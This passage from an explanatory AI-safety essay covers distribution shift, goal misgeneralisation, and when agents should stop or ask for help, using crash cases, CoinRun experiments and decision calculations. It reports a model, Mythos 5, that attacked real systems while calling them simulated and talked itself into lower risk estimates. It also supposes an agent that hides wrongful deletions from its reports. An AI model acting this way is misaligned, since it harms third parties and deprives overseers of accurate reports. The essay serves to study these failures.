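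WNYC quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This suggests an assumption the engineers made more than a shortcut the network learned, but both fail when a usual pattern doesn't hold. Here the pattern was that pedestrians cross at crosswalks, and the software failed on a pedestrian who crossed elsewhere.

The software was only one cause of the crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Uber told investigators that its later software would have recognised the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, the error was easy enough to correct, but Uber corrected it only after the pedestrian's death.

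In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side collision, and the car did it competently. A system can therefore be wrong about one fact and still do everything else well. Claude Mythos 5 likewise attacked real systems skilfully while describing them as simulated.

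The case with the highest stakes involved a Soviet missile warning system, not a neural network. On 26 September 1983, the system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Its satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, which resembled the flare of a launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would not begin with so few missiles and reported it as a false alarm. The failure was dangerous even though the system had no goal or plan, because the missiles that could have done the harm already existed. Nobody knows whether the Soviet leadership would have launched them if Petrov had passed the warning on.

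These cases show that a system can cause large harm without competently pursuing it. They are weaker evidence of how likely confusion is to cause a catastrophe, because each driverless car injured one person and a human stopped the missile alarm. If people keep confused systems away from weapons, power grids and similar equipment, the argument that large harm requires competence regains much of its strength.

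### Why unreported knowledge is worse at equal stakes

People can estimate how often a confused model errs by checking a sample of its work, because some of its errors will be in cases they can judge. The same check would not reveal the errors of a model that reports what people would believe, like the human simulator in the diamond vault.

The difference also affects how long the harm continues. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes 100 customer records a day. If it mistakes them for duplicates and lists them in its report, an engineer can check the list against the customer files and find the error on the first day. If it recognises that the records are real and leaves the deletions out of its report, the company may not find out until an audit three months later, after losing about 9,000 records. Each deletion does the same harm in both cases, but the delay $k$ is about 90 times as long in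 the second.

Retraining can then make the problem worse, because developers who judge runs by the model's reports will reward runs in which it didn't report the deletions.

When a model doesn't report something it knows, investigators might still find the truth with a probe. The comparison between unreported knowledge and genuine error also applies only when the stakes are equal. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow needs attention sooner than a film recommender that leaves something out of its reports.

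### When doubt should stop an action

Many decisions come before anyone has made a diagnosis, and the agent itself may be unsure of its situation. Suppose an agent in a security exercise starts with odds of 99 to 1 that its target is simulated. It then finds evidence that is 20 times as likely if the target is real. The odds fall to 99 to 20, so

$$P(\text{real}) = \frac{20}{99+20} \approx 17\%$$

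A simulation is still by far the likelier explanation, and an agent that asks only which explanation is likelier will continue. But it also has to consider what happens if it is wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the target is real, $B$ the benefit of completing a simulated exercise, and $H$ the harm of attacking a real system. Continuing is worthwhile only if

$$(1-p)\,B > p\,H \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{H}{B} < \frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{99}{20} \approx 5$$

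The agent should stop if the harm is more than about five times the benefit, and the harm of breaking into a hospital's computers is far greater than that. If the harm is 100 times the benefit, the agent has to be more than 99% sure that the target is simulated to continue. It was just short of that sure even before it found any evidence.

Asking the operators is often better than continuing or giving up. If asking settles the matter but reduces the value of the outcome by $c$, it is better than continuing when $c < pH$, and better than giving up when $c < (1-p)B$. With $B=1$ and $H=100$, the agent should ask whenever $c$ is less than 0.83, or 83% of what the task is worth.

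The calculation is reliable only if the agent's estimate of $p$ is accurate. Mythos 5 lowered its estimate when researchers asked why it was continuing, and an agent that can talk itself into a lower estimate can justify almost any action. For irreparable acts, a fixed rule such as "touch only the systems on this list" is safer because it doesn't depend on the estimate. Such a rule will make agents abandon some exercises that were in fact simulated, but that does much less harm than attacking a real system.

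### Caution and asking for help

Plaut has built a research agenda around a similar idea. Plaut treats distribution shift as inevitable, because no training set can cover every situation and the world keeps producing new ones, and also argues that no system can always generalise correctly, since the training data may leave the right answer open. Suppose a robot has learned to make coffee on an empty worktop and then finds a vase there. Its training doesn't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Constant human supervision becomes impractical with many robots, and a person may react too slowly. Plaut therefore wants agents to recognise unfamiliar situations, ask for help, and do something safe until it arrives.

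The theoretical part of the agenda starts from a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Trial and error fails because the agent can't undo a wrong choice. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can nearly match a mentor who shows it the right action when asked. Over time, both its average shortfall and the rate at which it asks approach zero.

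Sarah Liaw and Plaut proved a related result for an agent that has no mentor but can abstain for a reward of zero. They assumed that the reward for acting changes gradually as situations become less familiar. If acting earns 1 in a familiar situation and that reward can fall by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, acting can't do harm within a distance of 2 from that situation. The agent explores near its training data, stops acting where the results are bad, and always abstains far from that data.

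Both proofs require the agent to measure how unfamiliar a situation is, and shortcuts make this hard. A waterbird on land combines a familiar kind of bird with a familiar background. A similarity measure that depends mostly on background would group it with the landbirds, which is the same mistake the network makes.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether detectors could catch this kind of failure in CoinRun, the game in which an agent ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. They paired that agent with an expert that had trained with randomly placed coins and could choose the next action when asked. Over 1,000 levels, they compared several rules for when to ask:

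- Five rules measured uncertainty in the agent's choice of action, for example by asking when even its most likely action had a low probability.
- Two rules used Deep SVDD, which learns what familiar inputs look like and scores how far a new one is from them. One version examined the screen and the other examined the agent's internal representation of it.
- A baseline asked at random moments.

Every rule did better than never asking. But at the same rate of asking, the random baseline clearly beat the five uncertainty rules and roughly matched Deep SVDD. The agent rarely asked when it encountered the coin in the middle of a level. It mostly asked after reaching the end wall, when it had already made the mistake.

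To find out why, the experimenters trained two more policies on the test levels to decide when to ask. The policy that received the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the agent's internal representation asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and seemed to base its decisions on ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent doesn't represent the coin at all. If they are right, no detector that reads the agent's activations could detect that the coin has moved, and the agent has no unreported information about where it is. This evidence is indirect, and a probe trained to locate the coin would be a better test.

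Plaut also reports results from an unpublished follow-up by Pavel Czempin and colleagues, in which the expert keeps control for the rest of the level after the first request. Two standard novelty detection methods, Deep SVDD and an ensemble, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. According to Plaut, the best performer was a simple rule that asked with a fixed probability at every step, followed by one that asked when the agent's confidence in its action fell below a threshold. The fixed-probability rule probably works because an agent that is still playing after a long time has usually missed the coin, so the rule is more likely to ask in levels where the agent needs help.

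This success depends on the wall being harmless. If the wall killed the character, a request made there would be useless. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect similar success in high-stakes decisions, where the agent has to ask before its first mistake.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control in 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all of them fell far short of the best possible policy. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines two signals: several unfamiliar observations in a row and high uncertainty about the next action. Waiting for several observations makes sense because robots often recover after a brief run of unfamiliar ones. But a detector that also requires high uncertainty would probably miss an agent that confidently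 runs past the coin. Researchers are still building basic tests for this work, such as *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), which covers sensor faults, disturbances and slow changes in the environment.

Language-model agents are easier to make cautious because developers can give them instructions. Plaut and colleagues tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks that involved tools such as web browsers. They told the models that they could quit, and must quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. With this instruction, average safety rose by 0.40 and average helpfulness fell by only 0.03. A shorter instruction that only mentioned the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. The experiment didn't test a general reminder to be safe, so the option to quit may not explain the whole gain.

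Plaut concedes that an agent with a wrong goal may avoid asking for help. The proposed solution is to train agents to be uncertain about their objective, which gives them a reason to ask, but nobody has shown that this works in a large language model. Help can also run short when many agents are uncertain for the same reason. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered dark traffic lights across the city, and so many of them requested confirmation from remote staff at once that replies were delayed and waiting cars added to the congestion.

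### Matching the response to the failure

If an agent has a wrong goal, extra warnings may only postpone the harm. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead trains agents in situations where the intended goal and the wrong one lead to different behaviour. The method assumes that such situations are available before deployment and that the reward in them favours the intended goal. If none are available, developers need another safeguard, such as having the agent ask for help.

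The table gives a reasonable first response for each combination of explanation and stakes. The high-stakes column also applies when each error is small but many copies of the model share it, or when nobody would notice the error for a long time.

| Explanation | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | Collect cases where the cue fails, retrain, and measure worst-group accuracy | Remove direct control, and require a check that doesn't rely on the same cue |
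| Wrong goal | Correct the reward if it favours the behaviour; otherwise train where the two goals conflict | Withdraw the authority to act, even if the model accepts the correction |
| Unreported knowledge | Stop using the model's reports as labels, and check outcomes independently | Don't rely on the model unless people can verify the outcome without its reports |
| Not yet known | Keep the system running, save full records, and repeat the failed case with one change at a time | Stop the system, and assume its reports are unreliable until tests show otherwise |
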